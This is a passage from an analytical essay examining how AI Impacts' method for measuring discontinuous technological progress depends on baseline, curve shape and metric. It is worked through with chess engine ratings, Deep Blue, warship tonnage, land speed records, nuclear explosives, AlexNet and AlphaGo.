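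AI Impacts' rules don't forbid any of the 528. The explicit rule for starting a new trend applies only when growth gets *faster*. On slowdowns, AI Impacts says only that, after a few slow years, a steep stretch may look like noise in a flatter slope. This favors averaging over more years, so it counts against starting in 2003 or 2008.

The 2002 baseline is easier to defend because all the leaders from 2001 to 2007 ran on the same type of PC, so its rate of 35.2 points a year mostly reflects progress in software. But the 2008 leader ran on a new PC, so the comparison is between a gain from both software and hardware and a trend that comes mostly from software.

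### Averages, regression lines and random walks

An alternative to AI Impacts' simple average is a regression line, the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. For 1984 to 2007, the line rises by 53.4 points a year, compared with 56.7 for the simple average. Using the regression slope as the previous rate makes the 2008 jump 4.7 years instead of 4.3. The jump can also be measured from the line itself. The 2007 leader was 37 points below the line, so part of the next year's gain only closed that gap, and Deep Rybka 3 was 4.0 years ahead of the line.

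Using regression doesn't fix the problem with short baselines. For three evenly spaced points, the regression line has the same slope as a line from the first point to the last, so the estimate for 2006 stays at ten years. For 2008 to 2013, the regression line falls by 0.8 points a year, so the jump previously measured as 89 years becomes undefined.

There is also a theoretical case for using only the endpoints. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, described falling technology costs as a *random walk with drift*. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

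$$x_t = x_{t-1} + r + n_t$$

Here $r$ is the drift and $n_t$ is the shock. The best estimate of the drift is the average of the yearly changes. The intermediate values cancel in the sum, so the average is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years. This is AI Impacts' formula for the previous rate.

A random walk treats a jump as permanent, so a program that is four years ahead should leave its successors four years ahead too. Regression treats the jump as a temporary departure from a fixed line. On the Swedish list, the lead of 2008 had disappeared by the end of 2012, when the top rating was 18 points below the old regression line. This one episode favors regression, though the lead probably disappeared partly because SSDF kept the same test PCs until 2017.

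To test their model, Farmer and Lafond took 53 technologies, pretended to be at various dates in the past, and forecast later costs from earlier ones. Their main test used only the five most recent yearly changes and produced 6,391 forecasts. When they varied the number of yearly changes from four to 16, the errors shrank as they used more.

One can repeat the exercise with the Swedish ratings, forecasting the top rating for each year from 1997 to 2020. The forecasts use either the average gain since 1984 or the average gain over the previous five years, with the missing 1994 rating interpolated. The root-mean-square error is 66 points for the long baseline and 75 for the short one, or 43 and 52 without 2008. The long baseline's advantage is modest, but it supports AI Impacts' choice.

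Recent years carry some extra information. Farmer and Lafond found that their forecast errors were larger than independent shocks would explain, because a good or bad year tended to be followed by another of the same kind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested forecasts that relate cost to the total quantity produced so far instead of to time. These were only slightly better than forecasts based on time, and both usually missed in the same direction.

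### More data points or fewer

SSDF published lists more often than once a year, so a researcher could have used a denser series, or a sparser one like those for bridges and buildings. With the baseline still starting in 1984, the spacing changes the result for 2008 as follows:

| Time since the previous data point | Gain (points) | Previous rate (points per year) | Discontinuity (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
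| Almost none | 303 | 56.7 | 5.3 |
| 1 year | 303 | 56.7 | 4.3 |
| 2 years | 336 | 57.8 | 3.8 |
| 4 years | 438 | 58.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 years | 631 | 61.0 | 2.3 |

The first row assumes that the top rating was still 2935 just before Deep Rybka 3 appeared. If another program had already made part of the gain, the jump would be smaller.

Sparser data average the jump with the slow years around it, which makes it look smaller. Denser data can add at most one year to the published figure, because they change only the time subtracted at the end. But a denser series also contains many more short, flat stretches, and a researcher who used one as a baseline could find jumps almost anywhere.

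### Surprise relative to normal variation

Counting in years compares a gain with the usual speed of progress, but a gain can also be compared with how much progress usually varies. From 1984 to 2007 the top rating rose by an average of 57 points a year, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 49, if the two-year gain of 1995 is split equally between the years. The 81-point gain in 1997 was half a standard deviation above average, which is ordinary. The 303-point gain in 2008 was five standard deviations above average.

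So 2008 is less than halfway to AI Impacts' threshold by one yardstick and extraordinary by the other. For yearly data the two are linked by a simple formula. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the yearly gains, then

$$\frac{\text{gain} - r}{s} = D \times \frac{r}{s}$$

On the Swedish list, $r/s$ is about 1.2, so a discontinuity of 4.3 years is five standard deviations, and one of ten years would be almost 12. A year on this list can therefore be far out of line with the past and still not reach AI Impacts' threshold.

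Farmer and Lafond's data make it possible to compare chess with other technologies. They give the drift and standard deviation of yearly changes in the logarithm of cost, and dividing one by the other removes the units:

| Series | Standard deviation divided by yearly progress | Size of a ten-year jump (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.48 | 21 |
| Hard disks | 0.55 | 18 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 0.84 | 12 |
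| Top Swedish chess rating, 1984–2007 | 0.86 | 12 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.99 | 10 |
| Solar panels | 1.5 | 7 |

AI Impacts found the four-year jump notable "in the context of otherwise very regular progress". By this comparison, progress in chess was about as regular as progress in memory chips and less regular than progress in transistors. In all six series, ordinary variation would almost never produce a ten-year jump in a single year.

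Five standard deviations is less conclusive than it sounds, because 23 yearly changes give only a rough estimate of the spread. If yearly gains followed a bell curve with exactly this spread, such a year would come about once in five million years. Farmer and Lafond allow for this uncertainty by using a wider curve, Student's *t* distribution, which raises the chance to about one in 30,000.

The new test PC matters more. If its contribution is spread over seven years, the 2008 gain is only 200 points, or 2.9 standard deviations. The chance of such a gain is then about one in 220 in any given year, and about 13% at least once in 32 tested years. By this measure, 2008 was unusual but doesn't require a special explanation.

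The standard deviation also depends on the baseline. The yearly gains between 2003 and 2005 were nine and eight points, so their standard deviation is less than one point, and Rybka's 94-point gain in 2006 is more than 100 standard deviations above their average. Farmer and Lafond's formula for the average error requires more than three past changes, so it can't be used with a baseline this short. AI Impacts requires only two earlier points, which give a single past change.

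### Ship sizes and the shape of the curve

There is little doubt that the trend in chess ratings should be treated as a straight line, which makes the 2008 jump equal to 4.3 years of progress. An exponential curve would reduce the jump to 2.8 years, but that figure has no clear meaning because the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary. Adding 500 points to every rating would change the exponential result to 3.1 years and leave the straight-line result the same.

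Other metrics have a real zero, and for some of them the shape of the past trend determines whether there are any jumps at all. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* covers the largest class of Royal Navy warships from 1637 to 1876. Using the usual linear and exponential trends, it finds 11 jumps of more than ten years in tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity calculated from a ship's length and width. The series has only 23 testable ships, so a ten-year jump was almost normal. For displacement, the actual weight of the ships, it finds six jumps. Using a hyperbola, a curve that grows ever faster and becomes infinite at a definite date, removes all 17 jumps.

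HMS *Warrior*, one of the navy's first two iron-hulled, armor-plated warships, shows how this happens. The baseline runs from the *Sovereign of the Seas* of 1637, at 1,522 tons, to the *Howe* of 1860, at 4,236. *Warrior*, from the same year, measured 6,039. Each row below assumes that a different function of the tonnage $T$ changes at a steady rate:

| Trend | Quantity that changes steadily | *Warrior*'s discontinuity (years) |
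|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $T$ | 148 |
| Exponential | $\ln T$ | 77 |
| Hyperbola | $1/T$ | 37 |
| Steeper hyperbola | $1/T^3$ | 7 |

*Warrior* can be a large jump, a moderate one or one too small to report, depending on the past trend, even though every row uses the same ships and dates. AI Impacts puts the jump at 77 years under the exponential trend and nine under the steeper hyperbola, which it chose because $1/T^3$ falls in a roughly straight line.

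A hyperbola is an unreliable way to measure jumps near the date when it becomes infinite. The one for ship size becomes infinite in about 1869, though the real series ended at about 8,900 tons in 1876. Before 1869, no ship could be ahead of the trend by more than the years remaining, and from then on no ship could be ahead at all. The *Great Eastern*, a civilian ship of about 23,000 tons launched in 1858, therefore counts as a jump of only 11 years on the hyperbola, compared with 416 on the exponential trend. A ship of a billion tons would also have counted as 11. AI Impacts doesn't know why ship size would have followed a hyperbola, and someone who tries enough curves after seeing the data will usually find one that removes the jumps.

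Changing the curve can also make jumps bigger. In *Discontinuous Progress*, Nuño Sempere examined the record time for traveling around the Earth. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of a straight-line trend in the time taken, but 27.5 years ahead of an exponential trend, which treats every halving of the time as equal progress. The first round-the-world flight by plane in Sempere's data, in 1931, was 11 years ahead of the straight line and 40.5 years ahead of the exponential. This reverses the pattern for the ships because the record is falling, and an exponential decline flattens out, so the same improvement takes longer. The straight line has a worse problem, since it would eventually predict negative travel times.

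### Splitting the land speed record

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* uses only straight lines for the trend in the fastest cars' speeds. With one line through all the records, no car was as much as ten years ahead of the trend. When the researchers divided the history into several straight stretches, they found four jumps, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years.

The first two jumps in the land speed record came from early jet-powered cars in the 1960s. The record had been rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year just before the second jet car of 1964, and then rose by 164 miles per hour a year through 1965. The first cars in this fast period look far ahead of trend when compared with the short, slow period before it. But the records came so close together that none got very far from the long-run average. The clearest event is the change in the rate of progress, which a list of jumps shows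 only indirectly.

One car, *ThrustSSC*, made the other two jumps, breaking the record twice in the autumn of 1997. Dry Lakes Racers Australia's *Land Speed Records 1898-2002* lists the speeds needed to try another baseline. The figures here average the speeds over a kilometer and a mile where the list gives both, as AI Impacts does. The record rose from 626 miles per hour in 1970 to 633 in 1983, or about half a mile per hour a year. *ThrustSSC* reached 714 in September 1997, which was more than 130 years ahead of trend at the 1970-1983 rate. AI Impacts' figure is 25 years, which implies a previous rate of about two miles per hour a year and therefore a baseline that starts before 1970.

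In October the car reached 762 miles per hour on the same averaged measure. This second gain counts as only 13 years of progress, partly because it was smaller than the first and partly because the September run had already raised the past rate used for comparison. At the old rate of two miles per hour a year, it would have counted as about 23 years.

### Judgment and the "robust" label

AI Impacts is open about this sensitivity and published both answers for the ships and both for the cars. Grace wrote that the methods involve "many judgments, and much ignoring of minor issues", though she expected the broad outlines to be correct. AI Impacts meant the *robust* label to deal with this sensitivity.

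The label would rightly exclude the odd results from the Swedish list, since neither is a clear departure from an established trend. The ten-year jump of 2006 relies on a baseline of three ratings, and the 89-year jump of 2014 disappears when the baseline starts a year earlier. None of the four land speed jumps received the label either.

It offers less protection against a wrong curve. Grace counts *Warrior* among the robust jumps of 10 to 100 years, and notes that this holds if the trend is linear or exponential "as usual". She had reason to be wary of the hyperbola, which predicts infinitely large ships. But on that steeper curve *Warrior* isn't a ten-year jump, so its place on the robust list depends on deciding beforehand which curves to allow.

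## How the choice of metric changes the answer

HMS *Warrior* represented a jump of anywhere from 7 to 148 years of progress, depending on which curve is fitted to the earlier trend. Computer chess ratings rise in nearly a straight line when measured in Elo points, which seems to avoid this problem. In other units the same ratings follow a curve, and fitting a straight line to that curve can make an ordinary year's progress look like a jump.

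### Elo points, expected scores and odds

A more intuitive metric than a rating would be the share of the points that the best program could take from a fixed opponent, say one rated 2800, which is about Kasparov's level. Elo's formula gives the leader of 1984 an expected score of 0.12% against this opponent. By 1998 the figure was 12.38%, an average rise of 0.876 percentage points a year. In 1999 Chess Tiger 12.0 raised it to 23.40%, so

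$$D_{1999} = \frac{23.40 - 12.38}{0.876} - 1 = 12.6 - 1 = 11.6$$

In Elo points, the same program was only 1.3 years ahead of its trend. Changing the unit puts it past AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, even though the game results are the same. The table makes the same comparison for other years, using a baseline that always starts in 1984. The last column uses Deep Blue (performance rating 2853) instead of the PC program that led the list in 1997.

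| Unit and trend | 1997 | 1999 | 2008 | Deep Blue in the Swedish series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo points, straight line | 0.4 | 1.3 | 4.3 | 7.8 |
| Expected score against 2800, straight line | 5.5 | 11.6 | 7.1 | 95 |
| Expected score against 2800, exponential | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| Odds, straight line | 6.3 | 15.4 | 108 | 225 |
| Odds, exponential | 0.4 | 1.3 | 4.3 | 7.8 |

The first and last rows are identical because an Elo rating is a logarithm of odds. The odds here are the points a program wins for each point it loses, $E/(1-E)$. Against an opponent rated 2800, Elo's formula makes them

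$$\frac{E}{1-E} = 10^{(R-2800)/400}$$

Adding a fixed number of points to the rating $R$ multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, so linear growth in Elo means exponential growth in the odds. At 58.8 points a year, the average up to 1996, the odds grow by 40% a year.

While a program's expected score is low, it nearly equals the odds, so it also grows exponentially. This explains the figure of 11.6 years. The average gain since 1984 was 0.876 percentage points a year, but the expected score was already rising by 2.9 points a year from 1996 to 1998. Compared with the long-run average, even a normal year's gain would have looked surprisingly large.

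Under its own rules, AI Impacts would probably reject the 11.6-year figure, because the series clearly curves upward. The expected score rose from 0.1% in 1984 to 2% in 1991 and 12% in 1998. Measured against an exponential trend, 1999 is 0.9 years ahead. So a researcher who chooses a curve that fits the data gets a small jump in any of the three units.

Expected score has other problems. It depends on the opponent, whom somebody has to choose:

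| Rating of the fixed opponent | 1997 | 1999 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 2.5 | 3.1 | −0.1 |
| 2800 | 5.5 | 11.6 | 7.1 |
| 3200 | 6.2 | 14.9 | 47 |

These are straight-line results. Against an opponent rated 2400, the 2008 jump disappears because Rybka 2.3.1 was already scoring 96% and could gain little more. Against one rated 3200, the same jump equals 47 years of progress. Expected score also can't exceed 100%. After 2008 the top program's expected score against the 2800 opponent was 93%, so even a program that won every game in 2009 would have been only 0.9 years ahead.

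Odds don't have these faults. Replacing the opponent multiplies all the odds by the same factor, which cancels in the calculation, so the 108 years for 2008 would be the same against any opponent. Lewis (2026) argues for this scale in *General capability*, an essay on why AI progress is hard to measure. The underlying quantity is a player's *Bradley–Terry strength*, which *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* describes as the exponential of an Elo rating. Unlike a rating, strength has a true zero, which is the strength of a player who always loses. Doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against every opponent.

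On the odds scale, Deep Rybka 3's gain in 2008 is nearly five times as large as all the progress from 1984 to 2007. Few people would describe the history of computer chess that way. A straight line also forecasts the odds very badly, and fitting an exponential instead gives the same results as the Elo ratings.

In 2018, a reader discussing a graph of the chess ratings online wasn't sure whether to think of its jump as linear or exponential, or whether it brought general AI a little closer or a lot closer. Another replied that a jump consists of two points, one before and one after, and that any curve fits two points. The first reader had mostly meant the overall trend, and added that a jump on a straight line surprises people once, while a jump on an exponential adds to growth that they already underestimate.

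Only a trend has a shape, and that shape depends on the unit. The chess trend is linear in rating points and exponential in odds, and the graph alone can't show which unit matters for anything else.

### Deep Blue on five metrics

"The best chess computer" can mean several things. The Swedish series measures the best program on a standard PC. It doesn't include Deep Blue, and its 1997 rating is 0.4 years ahead of the trend. The Our World in Data chart shows largely the same metric, despite its title.

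If the metric is the best machine at any price, the series should include Deep Blue and its predecessors. Measured this way, the jump was 3.7 years, with a range from four years behind the trend to 11 years ahead.

A third metric keeps the computer fixed and lets only the program change. It can't be applied to Deep Blue, because it removes the contribution of Deep Blue's chips. On this metric, 1997 falls about a year behind the trend, because practically the whole gain on the Swedish list that year came from a faster test PC.

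Deep Blue compares even less well on strength per unit of computing. At 200 million positions a second and three minutes a move, it examined about 36 billion positions a move. In tests described below, Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, reached a similar rating with between 68,000 and 137,000 positions a move, roughly 260,000 to 530,000 times fewer. Sources differ on Deep Blue's speed (Internet Chess Club (2025), for example, gives 200 million positions a second for the 1996 machine), but a factor of two hardly affects this comparison.

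For its computing power, Deep Blue also compares badly with PC programs of its own time, which are a fairer standard than a program from 2016. By Hsu's lower estimate, its 480 chips did the work of 12 trillion ordinary instructions a second. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 100 MHz 486, a common PC processor of 1994, managed about 70 million. Even if the Pentium that ran Rebel 8.0 was five times as fast as the 486, Deep Blue had about 34,000 times its computing power, or 15 doublings. At SSDF's 70 points per doubling, that should have been worth over 1,000 points, but Deep Blue's lead over Rebel was about 516. The rule of thumb may not hold over so many doublings, and splitting a search among hundreds of chips wastes some of their work. Still, Deep Blue would not have set a record on a metric that adjusts for computing power.

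The last metric is whether a computer has beaten the world champion in a match. The answer changed from "no" to "yes" in May 1997. A yes-or-no metric can only change by jumping. The previous rate of progress was zero, so the formula gives infinitely many years of progress, and AI Impacts excludes such first changes.

| Metric | Is Deep Blue included? | Result for 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Best program on a standard PC | No | 0.4 years ahead |
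| Best machine at any price | Yes | 3.7 years ahead, very uncertain |
| Strength on a fixed computer | No | About 1 year behind |
| Strength per unit of computing | Yes, but no record | No jump |
| Champion beaten in a match | Yes | Infinite, or excluded |

Newspapers in 1997 were reporting the last of these, while AI Impacts measured the first.

### Old and new engines on different computing budgets

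The SSDF list can't separate software from hardware cleanly, because each program ran on only one or two machines. A contributor to the forum LessWrong, hippke, tried to separate them with an experiment to estimate how well a modern engine would have played on 1990s computers.

The first version, *Measuring hardware overhang*, appeared in August 2020. hippke ran 10,000 matches of Stockfish 8 against slowed-down copies of itself and against older engines, limiting how many positions Stockfish could examine. hippke then used old benchmarks to convert each limit into a processor speed and each speed into a year. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level, which hippke took as 2850, at 68 million instructions a second, the speed of a 486 from 1994. Better software alone would therefore have let a home computer match Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did.

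In July 2021 hippke repeated the test with more detail in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. Stockfish 8 started at a rating of 3302, taken from the CCRL list, with about 17.5 million positions a move. It then played matches against a copy with half as much thinking time, which in turn played a copy with half as much again, and so on for 12 halvings. The matches had 100 games at first and 1,000 in the second half of the ladder. Some of the steps were:

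| Positions per move | Rating | Points lost in the last halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17,476,000 | 3302 | – |
| 8,738,000 | 3288 | 14 |
| 1,092,000 | 3205 | 35 |
| 546,000 | 3097 | 108 |
| 136,500 | 2977 | 53 |
| 68,300 | 2802 | 175 |
| 17,100 | 2439 | 277 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 335 |

The steps are noisy, but an engine clearly loses far more points from a halving at the bottom of the range than at the top. The familiar 70 points per doubling is a value from the middle of the range. The gain also depends on the engine. At about four million positions a move, Stockfish 8 gained 20 to 28 points per doubling, while Houdini 3, in a similar experiment from 2013, was still gaining 70.

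This time hippke converted the results into years using measured Stockfish speeds on old processors. The PC needed to reach Kasparov's level changed from a 1994 model to a 1997 one. Ordinary PC programs reached that level around 2006, so the estimated gap between what the hardware allowed and what programmers achieved shrank from about 15 years to about ten.

The conversion to years remains the weakest step, and hippke allows for an error of "a factor of a few" in it. By the same benchmarks, a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 examined about 6,200 positions a second. At three minutes a move, that is 1.1 million positions per move, which corresponds to a rating of about 3200 on the ladder. If so, even the first estimate of the gap was too small. But very old machines have little memory, and a rating from matches between copies of one engine may not hold against other opponents.

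### Christiano's question

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, pointed out in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* that slowing down a new engine only partly answers the question. Programmers write for the computers they have, so a modern engine may be better partly because it was designed for fast machines. That advantage would be a poor measure of how much the ideas have improved. Christiano offered up to $10,000 for an experiment to separate the effects of better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers.

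His design has two matches. The first runs an old engine on its original hardware and measures how little computing the new engine needs to beat it. The second runs the new engine on modern hardware and measures how much computing the old engine needs to compete. Suppose the new engine wins the first match with 1% of the old engine's computing, but the old engine needs 10,000 times the new engine's computing in the second. The new software is then 100 times as efficient at the old engine's own task, and the remaining factor of 100 comes from adaptation.

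Before running any new tests, hippke predicted that computing would explain about 70% of the progress over 25 years and algorithms 30%. In support, hippke calculated that Stockfish had gained 700 points in eight years on constant hardware, while computing had grown 400-fold, worth 375 points. Christiano pointed out that these figures attribute 70% to algorithms, and hippke agreed. The 400-fold and 375-point figures are also inconsistent. At 70 points per doubling, a 400-fold increase is worth about 605 points, which would make the split nearly even. hippke probably meant a 40-fold increase, or one doubling every 18 months, which is worth 375 points.

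For the second match in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke wanted to use Fritz, a leading program of the 1990s, but its early versions couldn't communicate with modern testing software. Rebel 6.0 could, so it played instead, losing all 1,000 games against a current Stockfish on a modern computer.

A clean sweep gives only a lower limit on the rating gap. With a gap of about 1,130 points, Elo's formula predicts that the weaker side will score 1.5 points in 1,000 games, or three draws, so a much smaller gap would almost certainly have produced at least one draw. Rebel on a 90 MHz Pentium was already 1,129 points below Stockfish on the rating lists. The modern computer should have narrowed that gap considerably, but there is no sign that it did. However, the gap could be larger in fast games like these.

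hippke got usable numbers over a shorter period by matching Stockfish 3, from 2013, against Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good home computer processor became about eight times as fast in those eight years. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computing as Stockfish 13 to play on equal terms (uncertainty range 30 to 35). With eight times as much computing, Stockfish 3 gained 189 points.

The two versions were 379 points apart on the CCRL list, and hippke concluded that hardware explained half of the progress. Stockfish's developers, who test new versions against old ones, had measured a gap of 631 points. With that figure, hardware's share was 30%.

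Both shares look too high. The 379 points are the difference between two programs on comparable hardware, so they measure software alone. Faster processors added another 189 points, so hardware's share is 189 out of 568, or a third. The share is similar when measured by computing factors. The processor contributed a factor of eight, or three doublings, and the software a factor of 32, or five doublings, so hardware's share is three doublings out of eight, or 38%. Grace estimated hardware's share over a longer period at about half. All of hippke's games in this test lasted 30 seconds or less.

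### Jumps on a fixed computer

Taking hardware out of the metric makes jumps easier to find, because it lowers the past rate of progress that jumps are measured against. With a software trend of 28 points a year, a ten-year jump in one year requires 308 points instead of about 650. No program on the Swedish list came close to that. The best candidate, Deep Rybka 3, was 141 to 183 points better than its predecessor once the effect of its new PC is removed.

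A larger jump was possible in principle. If somebody had brought Stockfish 8 to the PC of 1997, and it had played at Kasparov's level as the 2021 estimate suggests, the Swedish series would have jumped by

$$\frac{2850 - 2337}{58.8} - 1 = 7.7 \text{ years}$$

Deep Blue's rating gives almost exactly the same figure. Ideas that nobody had yet worked out would have strengthened a home computer as much as 480 custom chips strengthened IBM's machine. Programmers developed these ideas gradually over the following decade, so the rating list rose smoothly. Hippke's first estimate for a 1997 PC, a rating of about 3000, would have made the jump 10.3 years.

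The answer also depends on which computer is held fixed. Suppose a new program plays as well as the old one with a quarter of the computing. On hippke's ladder, this advantage adds 34 points at the top and 536 at the bottom. Against a trend of 28 points a year, the 34-point gain puts the program 0.2 years ahead, and the 536-point gain puts it 18 years ahead. Earlier improvements would probably also have added more points on the slow machine, which would raise its trend and shrink the 18 years, but nobody has measured a trend at that level.

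Christiano's approach avoids this problem by fixing the level of play and measuring the computing needed to reach it. By this measure, Stockfish's software improved by five doublings in eight years. A ten-year jump would take 6.9 doublings in one year, so the new program could match its predecessor with less than a hundredth of the computing. Nothing in hippke's tests suggests such a jump, but they compare only the start and end of the period.

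Neural networks complicate any metric of this kind. hippke found that Lc0 needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on an old processor. A commenter on Christiano's question objected that playing takes much less computing than training. In Go, a trained network can beat old programs while running on a single processor core and barely searching ahead, but nobody could have trained it on 1990s hardware. Christiano had asked experimenters to leave out knowledge that took large computers to produce, or at least to measure its effect. A strict version of that rule would exclude neural engines from the fixed-hardware record.

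### Bombs, aircraft and telegraphs

The choice of metric also matters for other technologies, often more than it does for chess. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* first measures the energy an explosive releases per kilogram, compared with TNT. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful. The nuclear bomb of 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump of around 7,000 years of progress on an exponential trend and more than 3,000 years on the other trends tested.

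When it measured explosives by cost instead, AI Impacts saw no clear progress, though it had too few old prices to calculate a trend. Producing one more early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, while TNT cost about $10,500 and ammonium nitrate $5,600. Including development costs raises the bomb's figure to $111,000. The prices for conventional explosives leave out the rest of the bomb, so they somewhat overstate the cost advantage of conventional weapons.

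Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, guessed that progress is generally smoother on measures people care about, because they search hard for improvements and there are usually many small ones to find. She noted that nuclear weapons might be an exception, since one plane could deliver an atomic bomb, while the equivalent in ordinary bombs required many planes and crews. The total cost of destroying a target may therefore have fallen more abruptly than the cost of the explosive.

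Her guess fits chess programs well. Stockfish's developers test changes to the code by playing thousands of fast games. This method accumulates small gains in playing strength, so one would expect a smooth rating curve. IBM, by contrast, was aiming to win a single match against Garry Kasparov.

Atlantic crossings show another way a jump can arise. John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919, averaging 106 knots, about four times the record speed for ocean liners. AI Impacts counts this as a jump of 351 years in the speed of passenger travel across the ocean. Yet aircraft speed had been improving fairly steadily. AI Impacts found only one jump of more than ten years in records for airspeed alone from 1903 to 1976, a 19-year jump in 1956.

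The difference comes from range. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, Grace notes, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But a plane's speed didn't count toward the Atlantic record until it could fly some 1,600 miles without landing. When planes could do that, 16 years of progress in airspeed showed up in the record all at once.

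Deep Blue's 7.8-year jump in the Swedish series has the same cause, because that series doesn't count any of the earlier special-purpose machines. The match against the champion is also a threshold, so a computer rated 200 points below Kasparov gets no credit for being close.

Jumps of this sort are sometimes predictable. *Discontinuous Progress* observes that nobody could have foreseen rockets by extrapolating the speed of ships. For intercontinental missiles, Grace suggests following the new technology's own trend instead. A ballistic missile must fly very fast to cross an ocean, so anyone following rocket speeds could have forecast a sudden leap in how fast a weapon could make the crossing. Berliner used the same method to forecast a computer chess champion by 1998.

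The size of a jump can depend on a small detail in how the metric is defined. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was a jump of 2,085 years in the time needed to send a message of 140 characters. But the cable took 16 hours to send a message of 98 words, and Grace calculated that anything longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. If the metric had used a message longer than that, the cable would have shown no progress.

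### Is Elo the natural scale for chess?

There are good reasons to prefer Elo. It predicts results, and the Swedish list's ratings are based on more than 160,000 games. A 100-point lead means the same expected score at any level, and the number of years a jump represents doesn't depend on an arbitrary opponent or on where the scale starts. The formula also has some empirical support. According to Lewis, chess ratings switched from a formula based on the bell curve to the present one because the old one predicted too few upsets.

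Lewis adds that games are a favorable case for this kind of measurement, because being good at a game is nearly the same as being likely to win it, whereas a score on a mathematics test is only a rough sign of mathematical ability. The straight Elo trend also helps in practice, since converting a jump into years requires a past trend that one can extrapolate. It is a weaker argument that Elo is the *natural* scale, because one can usually find some metric that gives a smooth trend after the fact.

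Lewis also sees limits to equating skill with winning. The best engines would never lose to a human, but it would be odd to call them infinitely better at chess. They win partly by finding moves that no human would, but more by never making a clear mistake. How much avoiding mistakes should count depends on what "good at chess" means, which can't be determined from a rating.

The rating gap between two programs also depends on how they are tested. Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 are 379 points apart when they play many different engines, but 631 points apart when the developers test versions of Stockfish against each other. Top engines now draw so often that tournaments start their games from unbalanced positions. This separates the engines, but the ratings then measure skill at defending or exploiting positions that strong players would avoid in a normal game.

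Draws also limit how large a jump can be. At the Swedish (SSDF) list's average rate up to 2023, a ten-year jump in one year would require a gain of 551 points, which means the new program would have to score 96% against the old leader. In SSDF's last 40-game matches, the top engines finished level or one point apart. If an engine of that strength can draw more than about 8% of its games from the normal starting position, no opponent can score 96% against it.

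## The same measure on other AI records, and what the chess result is taken to prove

Draws limit how far a chess program's rating can jump, and other AI records have their own limits. Only two of AI Impacts' 21 case studies concern AI. One covers chess, and the other covers ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs label photographs. The contest's most famous result, in 2012, was also a jump of less than ten years' progress.

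### AlexNet in 2012

The contest began in 2010, and for two years every team mislabeled at least a quarter of the images. In 2012 AlexNet mislabeled 16.4%. It was a convolutional neural network, a type of program that learns to recognize small visual patterns anywhere in an image. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet three, four or six years ahead of the earlier trend, depending on the unit of error.

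The sums are easy to repeat. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives the best error rate of 2010 as 28.2%, and a rate of 25.8% for 2011 reproduces all three published figures. The error rate had therefore fallen by 2.4 percentage points in a year, so

$$D = \frac{25.8 - 16.4}{2.4} - 1 = 3.9 - 1 = 2.9$$

AI Impacts finds the error rate itself a less plausible unit of progress than its logarithm or its reciprocal, which is the number of images a program labels per mistake. Its reason is that halving an error rate of 2% should be harder than getting from 50% to 49%, though both are drops of one percentage point.

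| Unit | Progress from 2010 to 2011 | AlexNet's discontinuity (years) | Error rate needed for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.4 percentage points | 2.9 | Below zero |
| Logarithm of error rate | 8.5% fewer errors | 4.1 | 9.7% |
| Images per mistake | 0.33 more images | 5.7 | 13.3% |

Measured in the first unit, a ten-year jump was impossible in 2012, because even a program that labeled every image correctly would have been only 9.75 years ahead.

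The other two results depend on a single yearly change. If the winner of 2011 had mislabeled 26.7% of the images instead of 25.8%, AlexNet would have been 10.8 years ahead in images per mistake. AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous". A similar contest, Pascal VOC, had run since 2005 and might supply a longer baseline. But it used different images, so a researcher would first have to put the two sets of results on one scale. AlexNet's result is much weaker evidence of smooth progress than the chess result, which rests on 32 testable years.

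### AlphaGo

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, Lee Sedol in 2016 and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in 2017. It was an obvious candidate for a jump. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes AI Impacts' list of research projects, where the group called Go "particularly important" to check, using Elo ratings adjusted for hardware. Go is not among the case studies the group completed.

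The most detailed estimate in years is an informal one. Paul Christiano worked it out in September 2021 during a long online discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects AI progress to be far more abrupt than Christiano does. Go players measure differences in strength by the number of extra stones the weaker player needs at the start for an even game. Christiano used a "stone" to mean a fixed difference of about 230 Elo points. He thought Go programs had been gaining around 200 points a year, and that DeepMind's strongest later system was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. Allowing five years for the time that had passed,

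$$D = \frac{3200}{200} - 5 = 11$$

He attributed at least two of the 11 years to more hardware during play. He also thought that games between versions of the same program had exaggerated the differences at the top. Allowing for both, he estimated seven to nine years. He had said five or six earlier in the same conversation, and in a later note he settled on "probably 10".

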